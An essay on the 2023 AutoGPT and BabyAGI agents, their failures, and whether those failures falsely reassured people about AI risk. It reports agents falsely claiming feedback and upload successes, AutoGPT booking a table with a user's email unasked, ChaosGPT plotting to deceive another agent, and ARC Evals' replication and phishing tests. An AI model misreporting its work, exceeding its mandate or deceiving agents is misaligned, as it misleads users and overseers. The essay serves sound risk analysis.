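# False reassurance from the failure of early autonomous AI agents

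## The autonomous agents of 2023 and how they failed

An autonomous agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out successive actions towards a goal with little human input. AutoGPT and BabyAGI, two free programs released within days of each other in the spring of 2023, were the first agents to reach a wide public. AutoGPT's developers wrote that it would "autonomously achieve whatever goal you set". Most of those who tried it and wrote about it found that it got stuck in loops, made up facts and left work half-finished. The episode matters to arguments about AI risk because a public failure like this can make a technology look safer, or more distant, than it is.

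### How the programs worked

A language model is a program trained on a large body of text to predict which words come next. GPT-4, which OpenAI released on 14 March 2023, was the strongest one on public sale that spring. It "normally just outputs words" (Kahn, 2023, *BabyAGI is taking Silicon Valley by storm. Should we be scared?*), and by itself it cannot open a web page or save a file. It also keeps nothing between requests, so each new request has to include anything it needs to know about earlier work, and requests have a maximum length.

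A scaffold, which some developers call a "wrapper" or "harness", is ordinary code that makes up for these gaps by giving the model tools, a memory and a loop. To provide tools, the scaffold includes in each request a list of commands, such as searching Google or writing a file, and an instruction to answer in a fixed format that names one of them. The model still only produces text, but the scaffold reads the answer, runs the command and pastes the outcome into the next request.

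Chen spent an afternoon reading the code and, in *Exploring Autonomous Agents*, written for the investment firm Sequoia Capital, described AutoGPT as "a light prompting layer running on a recursive loop". In April 2023, Latent Space's newsletter essay *The Anatomy of Autonomy* pointed out that neither project had trained a new model. They repeatedly called OpenAI models that anyone could already pay to use.

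BabyAGI's loop is the easier one to follow, since the whole program had 105 lines of working code. Its author set out the steps on GitHub's *babyagi* page:

1. Take the first task off the task list.
2. Send that task to the model, along with the overall objective and relevant stored results. The model writes a result.
3. Store the result in a database.
4. Ask the model for new tasks in light of the result, then ask it to put the list in order. Go back to step 1.

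Suppose a user enters the objective "choose and write five how-to guides for Windows 11", with a first task such as "list five topics". On the first pass, the model writes five topics, the scaffold stores them, and the model turns them into five tasks, one per guide. On the second pass, the model writes the first guide, and the task list from step 4 should then begin with the second guide. Six passes should be enough to finish.

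The journalist Avram Piltch gave BabyAGI this objective for *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI Are AI’s New Hotness, But They Suck Right Now*, published in Tom's Hardware on 22 April 2023. The program wrote the first guide. It then replaced the whole list instead of moving to the second guide, and began again at number one, sometimes with a topic it had covered two steps earlier. It never finished, and Piltch had to stop it by hand. The design partly explains this. The model rewrites the task list on every pass, so a single poor answer in step 4 can erase the plan, and none of the four steps checks whether the objective has been met.

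The original BabyAGI also had no tools, so it could only write about the tasks it was meant to do. The *BabyAGI* page in the documentation of LangChain, a company that makes software for building agents, warns that without tools the program produces a list of tasks but no concrete results. AutoGPT, at about 7,300 lines of code, was the more ambitious of the two. It could search the web, read and write files, run code it had just generated and start other agents. By default it paused for the user's approval before each step. A "continuous mode" removed the pause, and Latent Space judged that mode "very likely to go wrong".

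### Who built them, and how fast they spread

Toran Bruce Richards, founder of the small Edinburgh company Significant Gravitas, published AutoGPT on the code-sharing site GitHub on 30 March 2023. He had wanted an AI that would email him the day's AI news. According to Fast Company Middle East's *Auto-GPT and BabyAGI*, he found that existing models struggled with long-term planning and wrote AutoGPT to get round that.

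Yohei Nakajima, who made BabyAGI, was a venture capitalist in Seattle and new to GitHub. It was popular that month to ask ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, how to start a business and then do whatever it proposed. Nakajima recalled on The Cognitive Revolution's *AI Agents, VC Insights on AI, and Building in Public* that he asked himself, "Could you just remove the person from that equation?" He showed a prototype on Twitter on 28 March and released the code on 2 April. The name was a friend's half-joking suggestion. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, roughly an AI that can do any intellectual task a person can, and Nakajima added a note saying he did not mean to imply that BabyAGI was one.

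GitHub users can "star" a project, which works like a bookmark. Stars measure curiosity rather than use, but they are dated, so they show how quickly interest grew. On 2 April AutoGPT had 2,104 stars, 1,509 of them added that day, according to Changelog Nightly's *Auto-GPT, MochiDiffusion, LMFlow, GPTeacher, ChatGPT-Plugins-Collection and more!* (2023). By 14 April it had 59,090, according to *Explore the Most Popular Projects and Stay Up-to-Date on the Latest Releases* (2023) from Tech Garden, a daily digest of popular code. Tech Garden counted 67,717 the next day.

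BabyAGI grew on a smaller scale, from 5,147 stars on 9 April to 12,854 on 1 May, by Tech Garden's count. AgentGPT, a similar program that ran in a web browser and needed no installation, went from 10,161 in mid-April to 20,242 on 1 May, by the same count.

### What testers found

Piltch's best session with AutoGPT took about 45 minutes and dozens of steps to produce a three-page website for a web design firm he had made up. He had told the program that the firm collects no user data, but it wrote a privacy policy listing names, addresses and browsing behaviour as data the firm might collect. On the home page, it also described a "team of experienced developers" that he had never mentioned.

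Language models were already known to invent facts, but the agents also claimed to have done things they hadn't. While drafting a Windows tutorial for Piltch, AutoGPT planned to test the draft on a group of users, and Piltch approved the step out of curiosity. About ten seconds later, the program reported that it had refined the text "based on the feedback received". There had been no users, and the text had barely changed. It also referred to its "successes" in uploading the website to a server, though it had no login details and, as far as Piltch knew, no means of uploading anything. A chatbot's reader can catch a false sentence, but an agent running in a loop adds it to the record that the next step builds on, and small error rates add up quickly over a long chain of steps.

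Other testers' agents also ran into obstacles. Chen watched agents request a page from Twitter, receive the standard error for visitors who are not logged in, and get no further. Asked to plan a unicorn-themed birthday party for a daughter, AutoGPT began by trying to open a file named "daughter_preferences.txt", which did not exist. A reviewer for the technology magazine New Atlas wrote that AutoGPT seemed better at talking about tasks than doing them. When the reviewer asked for a campfire songbook, it picked five easy songs and started assembling lyrics and chords, which the reviewer thought was a solid enough job. But AutoGPT often got stuck on an outside website and kept searching without progress.

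Agents also often got distracted. Sully Omar, a developer in Vancouver, built one to research the market for waterproof shoes, and it started researching shoelaces instead. "They get confused," Omar told Fast Company Middle East. "They're not able to understand 'I've done this—I'm going in a loop.'" In *Thoughts on LLM Agents*, the software developer Borretti described three patterns of failure. Some agents repeat the same steps. Some split a goal into subgoals, one of which amounts to "actually do the work", then keep splitting that one endlessly. The rest drift aimlessly, producing vague text. Borretti had yet to hear of AutoGPT or BabyAGI doing anything impressive.

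Every pass through the loop cost money because it required at least one paid request to OpenAI. GPT-4 cost $0.03 per thousand tokens of input (a token is about three quarters of a word) and $0.06 per thousand of output. A step that sent 4,000 tokens and got 500 back would cost 15 cents, and a hundred such steps would cost $15, whether or not they achieved anything. The notes to Significant Gravitas' *Auto-GPT* described the program as "just an experiment" and "quite expensive to run", and asked anyone who got it to work well on complex business problems to share the results.

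AutoGPT worked much better for Clayton O'Dell, a computer science student who asked it to find a well-rated restaurant in Lyon with a table for two the following Friday. He recounted in *Why I Fired My AI Agent* (The New Atlantis, Summer 2023) that the program drew up a task list, searched, and, when the results were poor, rewrote its own code to use another search engine. It then used his email address to book a table, which he had never asked it to do. The booking didn't bother him much, but he was alarmed to read on the program's website that continuous mode was "potentially dangerous" and that running AutoGPT in an isolated environment was strongly recommended. He then deleted everything he had downloaded.

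The story should be treated with caution, because O'Dell mentions no confirmation from the restaurant and the same software had reported a user survey that never took place. A couple of hours' testing cost him under 20 cents, which at GPT-4's price buys fewer than 7,000 tokens of input, so either the agent did little or it mostly used a cheaper model. Still, the story is a reminder that results varied. None of these testers ran a fixed set of tasks and counted successes, so their evidence is anecdotal. The anecdotes agree well enough to show that the agents were unreliable, but not to show how often they failed.

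### ChaosGPT

The best-known run of AutoGPT was a stunt by an anonymous user, who in early April 2023 named a modified copy ChaosGPT and gave it five goals: to wipe out the human race, rule the world, spread chaos, manipulate people into obedience and live forever. The user switched on continuous mode and posted a video of the result. According to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*, ChaosGPT ran on GPT-3.5, the weaker predecessor of GPT-4.

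ChaosGPT began by searching Google for the most destructive weapons. It found a news article about the Tsar Bomba, a nuclear device the Soviet Union tested in 1961, and decided to tweet about the bomb to attract followers. It started a second agent to help with the research. That agent replied that it was concerned only with peace, so ChaosGPT generated a plan to deceive it into ignoring its instructions. The plan failed and ChaosGPT went back to Google. By the time Vice published *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’*, ChaosGPT had posted two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

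People understandably found this funny. Vice quoted a user on AutoGPT's discussion server who had written "This is not funny", and disagreed, "for now, at least". The video passed 119,000 views in a week, according to Know Your Meme. So the first AI agent many people saw with openly murderous instructions got no further than searching the web.

Not everyone treated ChaosGPT as just a joke. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research group, agreed in its *AI Safety Newsletter #2* that ChaosGPT had neither the intelligence nor the means to do harm. But it argued that once somebody builds an AI that can cause severe harm, it takes only one person to ask for it, and in this case someone had asked within days. Oren Etzioni, the founding head of the Allen Institute for AI, told Kahn it was "easy to imagine scenarios where they would be difficult to control", but his most immediate worry was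 that the agents would run up large bills.

### How interest faded

In mid-April 2023, Latent Space reported that AutoGPT was at the top of GitHub's trending list. By autumn it had fallen well down the list. The log on Star History's *Significant-Gravitas/AutoGPT* page, which begins in late September, shows it on the all-languages list only twice in the rest of 2023, at 23rd on 12 October and 12th on 26 October. However, it led the narrower list for JavaScript projects on 10 October, and Significant Gravitas announced $12 million in venture funding that month.

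The slowdown in AutoGPT's GitHub stars is starker. Ecosyste.ms' *Significant-Gravitas / AutoGPT* page recorded 161,310 stars in about April 2024, about 94,000 more than a year earlier. At its mid-April 2023 pace, AutoGPT would have gained that many in eleven days. By 1 November 2026 the total was 187,900 and growing by about 200 a week. Nakajima archived the original BabyAGI in September 2024. Sequoia Capital's *“Goldilocks” Agents and the Power of Custom Cognitive Architectures*, apparently from 2024, says that projects like AutoGPT "skyrocketed in popularity" and then "died down just as quickly as reality didn't live up to the hype".

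Several of the testers still thought agents might work in the future. Piltch would not trust an agent "right now", but expected agents to improve as the models did. Chen thought truly working agents would have to wait for better models. The evaluation group METR later found that GPT-4 could manage only tasks that take a skilled person a few minutes, which fits Chen's view. Borretti was unsure, and listed explanations for the failures that ranged from models being one generation too weak to agents being impossible in principle, like perpetual motion machines.

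Which of those a person believed matters for their AI timeline, meaning their estimate of when AI will reach a stated level of capability. It also matters for how they rate agent risk, the chance of serious harm from AI systems that act on their own, whether through misuse, error or the pursuit of goals nobody intended. In *On AutoGPT*, Zvi Mowshowitz was already asking how worried people should be. What did people conclude from the agents of 2023 about agent risk and AI timelines, and were they right?

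## What false reassurance means

Someone who lowers their estimate of a risk after watching a failure may be making a mistake, or may be correcting one. Their reaction is false reassurance only if all four of these conditions hold:

1. They saw the failure or heard about it.
2. They lowered their estimate of a risk because of it.
3. They lowered the estimate by more than the evidence warranted.
4. They ended with an estimate that was too low.

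"Too low" means lower than the evidence available at the time supported, whatever happened later.

Suppose that in March 2023 Maria reasonably puts the chance of an AI agent causing a disaster within ten years at 20%. In April she watches AutoGPT get stuck in a loop. How far she should lower her estimate depends on how much more likely that failure was if no disaster is coming than if one is. Say she would expect such a crude program to fail 95% of the time if no disaster is coming, and 90% of the time if one is. By Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability, her new estimate should be (0.20 × 0.90) ÷ (0.20 × 0.90 + 0.80 × 0.95), or about 19%. Dropping to 5% instead would be false reassurance. These numbers are invented, and it is harder to say how far the real failures should have changed anyone's estimate.

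Overreacting to a failure doesn't always leave someone's estimate too low. If Paul had started at 60% and AutoGPT's failure had brought him down to 25%, he would also have overreacted, but his estimate would be closer to a reasonable figure than before. Someone who starts at 5% and drops to 4.7% has responded to the failure correctly, but their estimate is still too low because it was too low to begin with.

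### Reactions that resemble it

Relief about a present system is often justified. Anyone who concluded in April 2023 that ChaosGPT was not going to wipe out humanity was right, and the Center for AI Safety worried about future models but not about ChaosGPT itself. Incompetence doesn't guarantee safety, though, since some incompetent agents did harm in 2026.

People can be disappointed with a product without forming any view about risk. Piltch thought the agents worked poorly and expected them to improve. A user who gave up on AutoGPT because it wasted money might have been just as worried about future agents as before. The collapse of interest on GitHub is therefore weak evidence that anyone felt safer.

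Dismissal that predates the failure is harder to spot, because it can produce the same words as false reassurance. Someone who has believed for years that talk of AI risk is marketing may gleefully share the news that ChaosGPT had 19 followers, even though the failure didn't change their mind. One check is to look at what they wrote before April 2023. Another is to ask whether they would have dismissed a working agent as hype too. If so, the failure isn't the reason for their belief.

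People can also keep their own estimate of a risk and lose trust in those who warn about it, which is the cry-wolf effect.

### How it can arise

One way to be falsely reassured is to mistake a level for a trend. Testing AutoGPT for an afternoon shows roughly how capable agents are at the time, but the danger over the next ten years depends mostly on how capable they become. An agent that can handle five-minute tasks is equally unimpressive whether agents could already do that a decade ago or could manage only one-minute tasks last year. A single test can't show which history is true, though the two should lead to very different forecasts.

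People also judge decisions by how they turn out, even when the outcome was partly luck, a tendency psychologists call outcome bias. Jonathan Baron and John Hershey demonstrated it in a 1988 experiment with only 20 students. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the experiment online with 692 people. Participants read about a 55-year-old man with a heart condition. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and raise his life expectancy from 65 to 70, but 8% of patients die from it. In some versions the patient chose to go ahead, and in others his physician did. Some participants then read that the operation had succeeded and others that it had failed, and all rated the decision from −3 to 3.

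The decision was equally good whether it succeeded or failed, because nobody could have known the outcome beforehand. Yet participants rated it 0.77 to 1.1 standard deviations higher after a success, a large difference for a psychology experiment. The gap was still 0.64 among those who said outcomes shouldn't count, but that group was so small that the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.21 to 1.08.

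Letting AutoGPT run in continuous mode was also a decision made under uncertainty. Since nothing terrible happened, people can easily conclude that it was safe and do it again with a more capable agent. But Aiyer and colleagues measured how people rate past decisions, not how they forecast risks, so their experiment is only indirect evidence that people reason this way.

The last route to false reassurance is keeping an old impression after the technology has changed. Suppose someone tries a chatbot five times, remembers the worst answer and relies on that memory for the next year. That answer was unrepresentative to begin with, and by the end of the year the model that produced it may have few users left.

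A person can react sensibly to a failure and become falsely reassured later by not looking again. Maria might lower her estimate to 19% in 2023, only for new evidence to support 40% by 2025. If she stays at 19% because she still pictures AutoGPT getting stuck in loops, she is falsely reassured. So a person's estimate has to match the evidence at the time they hold it, not just the evidence on the day of the failure. Most people have no reason to keep retesting AI agents, which takes time and money, but they should then be less confident in what they remember.

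### Experiments on near misses

The closest experimental evidence comes from research on near misses, which are events that could have caused harm but did not, partly by luck. In a 2008 study, *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Robin Dillon and Catherine Tinsley of Georgetown University asked students, as well as NASA employees and contractors, to rate a project manager. In one version the manager's mission succeeded, in another it escaped failure by luck, and in a third it failed. Participants rated the lucky manager about as highly as the successful one, and rated the manager whose mission failed lower.

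Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses change people's decisions. They gave two groups the same data about failures, and gave one group an extra paragraph about an earlier near miss. In one version of the task, students decided on a vehicle's daily operations. They had estimates of the likely wheel damage, and their pay depended on the results. People with the near-miss information were more likely to choose the riskier option.

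Surviving a danger can be real evidence that it is smaller than it seemed, but Dillon and Tinsley concluded that sensible updating doesn't explain the participants' reaction well. People felt safer after a near miss, but did not necessarily lower the probability they gave to failure. In *Close encounters*, a later summary of the research, Dillon suggests that a near miss changes how dangerous the event seems, not how likely people think it is.

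Someone might keep saying the risk is 20% while behaving as if it were 5%. In the definition of false reassurance, "estimate" should therefore cover the risk implied by a person's choices as well as any number they give. A survey of stated probabilities alone could miss this kind of reassurance.

The effect also appeared with natural disasters. In *Why Near-Miss Events Can Decrease an Individual's Protective Response to Hurricanes*, Dillon, Tinsley and Cronin (2011) found that people with information about a near miss were less likely to buy flood insurance. According to Newswise's *Disaster near misses can produce sense of security*, this was true of risk experts as well as the general public. In a second experiment, participants decided whether to evacuate before a hurricane, and near-miss information still had a strong effect when the researchers varied the stated probability of damage.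 The researchers attribute the effect to people mistaking good luck for resilience.

People make a similar mistake even when outcomes are plainly random. In the experiments in *People calibrate future expectations to past performance when predicting transparently random events*, participants guessed the results of five coin tosses and then bet on how many of the next five they would get right. They could take a sure 25 cents or try for as much as $8, which required five correct guesses. Those who had guessed well the first time made riskier bets.

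Near misses don't always reassure people. Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012), in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, used scenarios about hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that did not occur took more risk afterwards. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened counteracted this effect and encouraged precautions. Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, found that a near miss without visible damage made people more optimistic, which helped to explain why they took fewer precautions. Near misses with vivid signs of harm did not have this effect.

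Most of this evidence comes from hypothetical scenarios, and the evidence from real life is mixed. In *Factors of influence on flood risk perceptions related to Hurricane Dorian*, de Wolf, Robinson and colleagues (2024) surveyed 871 Florida residents in 2019 as Dorian, a Category 5 hurricane, approached. Dorian never made landfall in Florida, and when the researchers surveyed 255 of the same households some months later, people were less worried about flooding. However, there was no survey from before the storm, so worry may have just returned to its normal level. *Time-Varying Risk Aversion* used data from a phone app and found that drivers became more careful after nearly having an accident, driving about 13 kilometres less and cutting their use of highways by 43%. A near-accident probably feels much more like a disaster that almost happened than a hurricane that turns away at sea does.

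### Was ChaosGPT a near miss?

In some ways ChaosGPT looks like one. Its user let it run unsupervised, no harm followed, and nobody's precautions deserve much of the credit.

But an event is a near miss only if it had a real chance of ending badly, and ChaosGPT had practically none. A hurricane that turns away at the last moment could have destroyed the city, whereas ChaosGPT could do little more than search Google and post tweets. If its user had run it a thousand times, humanity would almost certainly have survived every time. People were safe because the program was incompetent, not because they were lucky. So the experiments do not show that people who laughed at ChaosGPT were underestimating it.

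The people in the hurricane experiments treated luck as lasting protection. Someone who watched ChaosGPT fail could make the same mistake about its incompetence, which protected everyone in April 2023 but would stop doing so if the models improved enough. Nothing about the failure shows when that would happen.

Some of the 2023 agents did produce near misses, on a smaller scale. The restaurant booking that O'Dell never asked for did him no harm, and he could have taken that as a sign the program was safe. Instead, he deleted the program after reading the warnings. In Tinsley and colleagues' terms, he saw a harm that almost happened.

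### Three hard cases

It can be reasonable to lower only a near-term estimate of risk, since agents that can't finish a how-to guide are some way from causing a catastrophe. For example, before AutoGPT someone might give a 1.5% chance to a first disaster in the next two years and an 18.5% chance to one in the eight years after that. Afterwards they cut the 1.5% to 0.5% and leave the 18.5% alone, so their ten-year total falls from 20% to 19%. But if they say only that "the risk from agents has gone down", nobody can tell whether they have made a mistake, because they haven't said which period they mean.

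Someone might think the risk is tiny because they expect governments to ban autonomous agents before the agents become dangerous. If that is naive, their estimate is too low, but AutoGPT's failure did not cause the error. People usually have several reasons for their estimate, and then the failure is responsible only for the part of the error that would disappear if they had never heard of it. Other people would find that part hard to measure, because the reasons someone gives in an argument are often not the ones that convinced them.

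The most difficult case is someone who reasons well and is still surprised. Suppose that in April 2023 a careful forecaster looks at the failed agents, takes into account that better models are coming, and gives a 10% chance that by the end of 2026 agents will be able to do a day of skilled work unaided. If this then happens, the forecast was not necessarily too low. Things with a 10% chance should happen one time in ten, so a single surprise is only weak evidence of bad reasoning. A long run of surprises in the same direction would be much stronger evidence.

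Hindsight bias makes it hard to judge this forecaster fairly afterwards. *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) attributes the bias to people not realising how much seeing an event has changed their view of the world, which makes the event seem more predictable than it was. Baruch Fischhoff first tested this in 1975, in an experiment described in the online essay *Hindsight bias*. Students read about a war between the British and the Gurkhas in 1814, which had four possible outcomes. Four groups were each told that a different outcome was the real one, and a fifth was not told how the war ended. All the students then said how likely they would have thought each outcome beforehand. They gave a higher probability to whichever outcome they believed had happened (*I knew it all along*). In a later experiment, the bias persisted even when people knew about it and tried to avoid it.

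Roese and Vohs (2012), in *Hindsight Bias*, counted more than 800 scholarly papers on the subject, but attempts to repeat the original experiment have had mixed results. FORRT's replication database lists three attempts in its entry *Hindsight is not equal to foresight*. One, with 890 participants, found a gap of 0.60 standard deviations, and the other two failed.

The bias can have serious consequences. *Looking Backward and Forward on Hindsight* (Bernstein et al., 2016) discusses a group of scientists and a former official in Italy who did not warn the public before an earthquake killed about 300 people. In 2012 a court sentenced them to six years in prison for manslaughter. Bernstein et al. think the court probably blamed them for not knowing what became clear only after the earthquake. An appeal court later overturned most of the convictions.

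Hindsight bias can also affect anyone who now looks back at 2023. Later progress in AI does not by itself show that an earlier judgement was careless. People can't reliably check by remembering how things seemed to them, since Roese and Vohs describe the bias as an inability to recapture the uncertainty that came before an event. What people wrote at the time is better evidence. For example, Chen wrote in 2023 that agents would have to wait for better models, which was a sensible reading of the failures however long those models took to arrive.

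## What the failures of 2023 were evidence for

Chen took the failures to mean that agents needed better models. Thane Ruthenis, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, drew a more comforting conclusion in an April 2023 online debate with Seth Herd, who works on AI safety. Herd had suggested that programs like AutoGPT might turn GPT-4's first signs of general intelligence into full general intelligence. Ruthenis thought AutoGPT's performance was evidence against this.

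### The argument for relaxing

Ruthenis's reasoning can be set out in five steps:

1. A model able to wipe out humanity could do it alone or in a minimal scaffold. If a crude scaffold doesn't make a model dangerous, a slightly better one won't either.
2. AutoGPT is a crude scaffold, and GPT-4 achieved little in it.
3. People can therefore probably relax about GPT-4 altogether.
4. If bigger and bigger models of the same design keep failing in such scaffolds, and in exactly the same way, the whole design is probably safe.
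5. GPT-4 is failing in the same way that GPT-2 or GPT-3 would have.

The argument depends mostly on step 1. Ruthenis believed that whatever thinking a language model does happens in the calculations behind each word, and that the notes an agent writes to itself are a much weaker kind of thinking. On this view, a generally intelligent model would notice that the scaffold let it act, work out how to put its thoughts into words, and make even a stupid scaffold work. GPT-4 hadn't done so. Ruthenis thought the fault lay in the model's parameters, the numbers set during training and fixed afterwards, and so didn't expect any improvement to the scaffold to fix it.

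Ruthenis claimed only that AutoGPT's performance, if it was evidence at all, was evidence for safety, and was not certain that later GPT models would be safe. Ruthenis also admitted relying on background beliefs the debate had not covered, and joked about how foolish the argument would look if somebody added one silly trick to AutoGPT the next month and it killed everyone.

Herd asked what would happen when improved scaffolds ran a much stronger model, such as a future GPT-6. Ruthenis answered that the same reasoning would apply, so GPT-6 would be dangerous in a minimal scaffold or not at all. Herd replied that human intelligence relies vitally on linking one thought to the next, and that an agent's loop tries to do roughly the same thing. But Herd granted that a language model already does much more sequential work to produce one answer than a person does in one thought. They ended on good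 terms, each thinking the other had not yet seen the full reasoning.

### A more careful test

In April 2023 the evidence for step 2 was anecdotal. Better evidence came later that year from ARC Evals, the group that became METR. *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023) examined how close agents were to "autonomous replication and adaptation". An agent with this ability could earn money, spend it on computing power, install copies of itself on new machines and switch strategies when one failed.

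The researchers built four agents. One put the release version of GPT-4 in a simple scaffold that could run commands and record reasoning. Another put the same model in a more elaborate scaffold that could also browse the web and hand tasks to fresh copies of the agent. The other two used nearly the same elaborate scaffold, one with a pre-release version of GPT-4 and one with Anthropic's Claude. Each agent tried each of 12 tasks once, for 48 runs in all. They chose tasks easier than replication, so an agent capable of replicating should manage most or all of them.

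The agents completed the task in nine of the 48 runs and partly completed it in three others. All four agents found a password stored in a file system. Two made a phone call through an online service, two looked up a vote count on Wikipedia, and one listed the BBC's most-read articles. No agent completed any of the other eight tasks, which included setting up a Bitcoin wallet and counting the dogs in a picture.

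The longest run the researchers describe was a phishing attack on a student who had agreed to take part. The agent took more than a hundred actions, researched a different person with the same name, made an unconvincing web page and got stuck clicking the wrong thing. In another run, an agent had to make sure its scaffold would always restart after a crash. While testing its solution, it issued a command that would have shut the scaffold down if the researchers had not substituted a dummy.

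Public testers had described the failures fairly accurately. One of the four agents got stuck in a repetitive loop on more than half of the tasks it didn't complete, and agents also made up results and misread the causes of errors. Agents could recover from some mistakes, especially when the error message was informative.

Kinniment and colleagues concluded that their agents were far from being able to replicate, and that casual users of those models were very unlikely to get close. But the researchers warned that the results put no upper limit on the risk from a model, because other people could train it further, write a better scaffold or give it better tools. They also could not rule out dangerous agents in the near future, especially with the next generation of models, which might use 100 times as much effective computing power. They knew of no evidence that scores on tests like theirs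 rise smoothly as models grow, so they could not tell from a low score how far away success was.

### Which steps hold up

Step 1 is most convincing for the most extreme systems. If a model could outwit all of humanity, clumsy software would hardly stop it. But much less capable models can also be dangerous. A model might be able to break into a company's computers if it had a working browser and a reliable memory, but lose track of the task without them. It would look harmless in AutoGPT and become dangerous once somebody wrote better software around it, even if nobody trained a new model.

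Scaffolds made some difference even in 2023. The release version of GPT-4 completed four tasks in the elaborate scaffold and at most two in the simple one. This is weak evidence, because each agent had one try at each task and one of the extra successes came on a task that the team had used, at least in part, to develop its browsing tool. Training made a difference too, as the release version completed a few more tasks than the pre-release version. A test result for "GPT-4" therefore depended on which version was tested and in which scaffold.

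Even with the extra two or three tasks, GPT-4 was still far from replicating, and nobody has since turned it into a catastrophic agent. Ruthenis was right to relax about GPT-4, although AutoGPT's failure alone was weak evidence for that. The famous ChaosGPT run was no evidence about GPT-4, because it used GPT-3.5.

Step 5 turned out to matter more. The argument from repeated failure loses its force if the reasons for failure change from one model to the next, and some of them did. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) compared 31 failed runs by a version of GPT-4 with 32 by a later model. The later model used tools much better and was much more likely to adapt after a mistake, whereas GPT-4 would repeat the failed action. Agents still seemed to struggle in messier settings, where they got no feedback on their progress or had to seek out information.

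Someone who called the agents harmless in 2023 might have meant any of these:

- AutoGPT can't cause a catastrophe.
- GPT-4 can't cause one in any scaffold.
- Agents built from language models never will.

The failures are strong evidence about AutoGPT, because people watched AutoGPT itself fail. Extending the conclusion to GPT-4 in any scaffold requires assuming that no scaffold or further training would have let it succeed. Kinniment and colleagues' results make that fairly plausible, since their agents failed at tasks much easier than replication. Extending it to all future agents requires assuming that the failures had a cause no later model could remove, and watching one generation of models fail can't establish that.

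### How far the failure should have moved anyone

The same failure can bear very differently on each of these claims. Suppose that in March 2023 someone gives equal odds to three hypotheses. "Never" means agents built from language models never become capable enough to be dangerous. "Soon" means they become that capable within a few years, but aren't yet. "Already" means GPT-4 is capable enough and only needs a scaffold.

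Agents then fail in public. If Never is true, failure was certain. Soon gives failure in 2023 a probability of 95%, since the models aren't ready. Already gives it 20%, because even a good enough model might have had bad luck with its first scaffolds. Bayes' theorem then gives the last column:

| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of failure in 2023 | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 33% | 100% | 47% |
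| Soon | 33% | 95% | 44% |
| Already | 33% | 20% | 9% |

The failure is strong evidence against Already but barely helps distinguish Never from Soon. It even makes Soon more likely than before, because Soon gains some of the probability that Already loses.

These numbers are invented, and the starting odds matter a lot. In the example, the chance that agents are dangerous now or will be within a few years falls from 67% to 53%. That is a real reason for relief, but it comes entirely from giving up the idea that GPT-4 was already enough. The people AutoGPT had alarmed most therefore had the best reason to feel better when it failed. Someone who had given only a 2% chance to GPT-4 being enough, and split the rest equally, would go from 51% to 49%.

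A sceptic could object that 95% is too high, because if capable agents were only a few years away, the first ones should have shown more promise. Lowering the figure to 70% gives Never 53%, Soon 37% and Already 11%. People who agree about everything else can still disagree about how surprising such a poor performance would be if success were near.

The same arithmetic shows that step 4 is partly right. Suppose the next two generations of models also fail, and Soon gives those failures probabilities of 70% and 40%. Leaving Already aside, Never would rise to about 79% and Soon would drop to 21%. A run of failures can therefore be strong evidence that a whole approach won't work, but only if the models fail when Soon predicts success. Nobody expected GPT-2 or GPT-3 to run a business unaided, so adding their failures to GPT-4's made almost no difference. In April 2023, the run of failures that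 Ruthenis's argument depends on had barely started.

### Why an agent can fail badly just before it works

Suppose a task has *n* steps, an agent gets each step right with probability *p* whatever happened before, and a single mistake ruins the task. The agent then finishes with probability *p*ⁿ. Setting *p*ⁿ = 0.5 gives the length of task it completes half the time, *n* = ln 0.5 ÷ ln *p*.

| Success per step | Task length completed half the time | Chance of finishing 100 steps |
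|---|---|---|
| 90% | 7 steps | 0.003% |
| 95% | 14 steps | 0.6% |
| 99% | 69 steps | 37% |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 90% |

Someone testing agents on 100-step tasks would see almost no successes at 90% accuracy per step and very few at 95%, although the error rate has halved. At 99%, the agent finishes more than a third of the time. When errors are rare, the task length at which an agent succeeds half the time is roughly 0.69 divided by its error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles that length. If developers keep halving the error rate at regular intervals, task length grows exponentially, even though accuracy per step rises only from 99% to 99.5% to 99.75% and seems to be levelling off.

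Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) use this formula in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* to argue that tests made of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is. They take its assumptions from slides that the AI researcher Yann LeCun showed at a debate in March 2023, one of them titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", but they draw an optimistic conclusion from the same mathematics that made LeCun pessimistic. Under the formula, long tasks are hopeless while *p* is low and quickly become feasible if *p* gets close to 1, but the formula can't be used to predict whether *p* will get that high.

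So the formula is only a partial answer to the sceptic's objection. Early agents could perform terribly and still be a few improvements away from being useful, but they could also have stayed terrible. Which outcome was more likely depended on whether anyone could make the individual steps more reliable.

### Where the formula fails

Real agents break all of its assumptions. Kinniment and colleagues saw that some mistakes are recoverable. An agent that catches half of its mistakes in time effectively halves its error rate.

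The chance of a mistake at each step also changes as a task goes on. Sinha and colleagues gave models a dictionary that matched common five-letter words with whole numbers from −99 to 99. On each turn the model received a word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. This took no planning or outside knowledge, and all but the smallest models got the first step right nearly every time. Yet even the best model in that experiment, Qwen3-32B, had made an error in more than half of its runs by turn 15.

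One possible cause was the growing length of the record that the model had to read. To separate this from the effect of earlier mistakes, the researchers rewrote the record. When they gave very large models a record with no errors, accuracy was still nearly perfect at turn 100. The more wrong answers they planted in the record, the further accuracy fell. Making models bigger did not solve this. The researchers suspect that the problem comes from training models to predict likely text, since the most likely continuation of a record full of mistakes is another mistake.

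The same effect probably helped keep AutoGPT stuck, because its loop fed failed actions back to GPT-4. Sinha and colleagues didn't test AutoGPT, but they found similar behaviour in agents on more realistic tasks.

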